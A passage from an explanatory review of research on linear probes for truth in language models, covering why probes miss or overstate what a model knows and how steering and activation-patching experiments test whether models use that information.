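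These probes seem to detect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, true or false, so they are good at finding guesses but poor at finding errors that the model learned. The link to the training data is indirect, though, because Cheang and colleagues used Wikipedia page views to estimate how often each subject appeared in that data.

### Why a probe may fail

A probe can also miss an answer that the model has. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered true and false statements without changing their meaning, by adding typos, reordering words or translating them into French and Spanish. Llama 3.1 8B separated true from false among the original simple statements with an AUC of at least 0.96. The AUC fell as the text became more unusual.

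Haller and colleagues trained new probes on the altered text, so the drop can't be due to old probes failing to transfer. Non-linear probes also did worse on the altered text. The decline was about as steep on exam questions the model had answered correctly in their original form. A probe's failure on one wording is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a fact, and so is a wrong answer to one wording.

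Sometimes the probe is simply too limited. In the one-layer model of Ravfogel and colleagues, a linear probe found no truth signal just before a step called normalisation, and found a clear one just after it. Normalisation divides a hidden state by its length and adds no information about the statement. It can still make a signal linear, as a simplified example with two numbers per state shows:

| Statement | Before normalisation | Length | After normalisation |
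|---|---|---|---|
| True | (3, 0) | 3 | (1, 0) |
| False | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| False | (3, −4) | 5 | (0.6, −0.8) |

Before normalisation, the true statement lies exactly halfway between the two false ones, so no straight line can separate it from both. After normalisation, a probe only has to check whether the first number is above 0.8. Researchers who had probed the network before normalisation would have concluded that the signal was absent.

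### Does the model use what the probe finds?

A probe can succeed by using information that the model doesn't use to produce its answer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes trials in which a model chose the wrong value from a set of candidates. A probe on the final layer recovered the right value 74% of the time, 37 times the chance rate. The model evidently didn't use this information to choose its answer.

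The probe may even compute an answer that the model hasn't. In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), linear models trained on hidden states with only a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language model's written answers did. The hidden states may contain the statistics themselves. But they might contain only related facts, such as whether a region is urban, and the probe could learn from the labelled examples that urban regions have higher incomes.

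Changing the hidden states during a run gives stronger evidence. Ravfogel and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B a series of statements about which languages people speak. After two false statements, the probability of the right answer to the next one was 4.55 times lower than after two true ones. They averaged the hidden states at one layer separately for true and false statements, and added three times the difference between the two averages to the model's activity. The right answer tended to become more likely, even after false statements. The direction a probe uses to separate true from false therefore affects the model's output, at least on these sentences. Adding a random vector of the same length would be a good control, since any large change can disturb a model.

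Another kind of intervention copies a hidden state from one run into another. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) took hidden states from runs in which a model reasoned in writing and inserted them into runs in which it had to answer immediately. On average, 17% of the states recovered the right answer in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. However, the inserted states may carry a result that the model worked out only by reasoning. In that case, the direct run lacked the computation needed to reach the right answer and never contained it.

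Even a successful intervention doesn't show why the model answered wrongly. If steering a model towards truth changes its answer from "Chicago" to "Honolulu", the model had stored Obama's birthplace, but its original error could still be inherited from the data or capacity-limited. Concealment decreased with model size in the logic task, where the probe's lead over the answer margin fell from 0.076 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.008 at 8 billion, so using a stored answer may itself require capacity.
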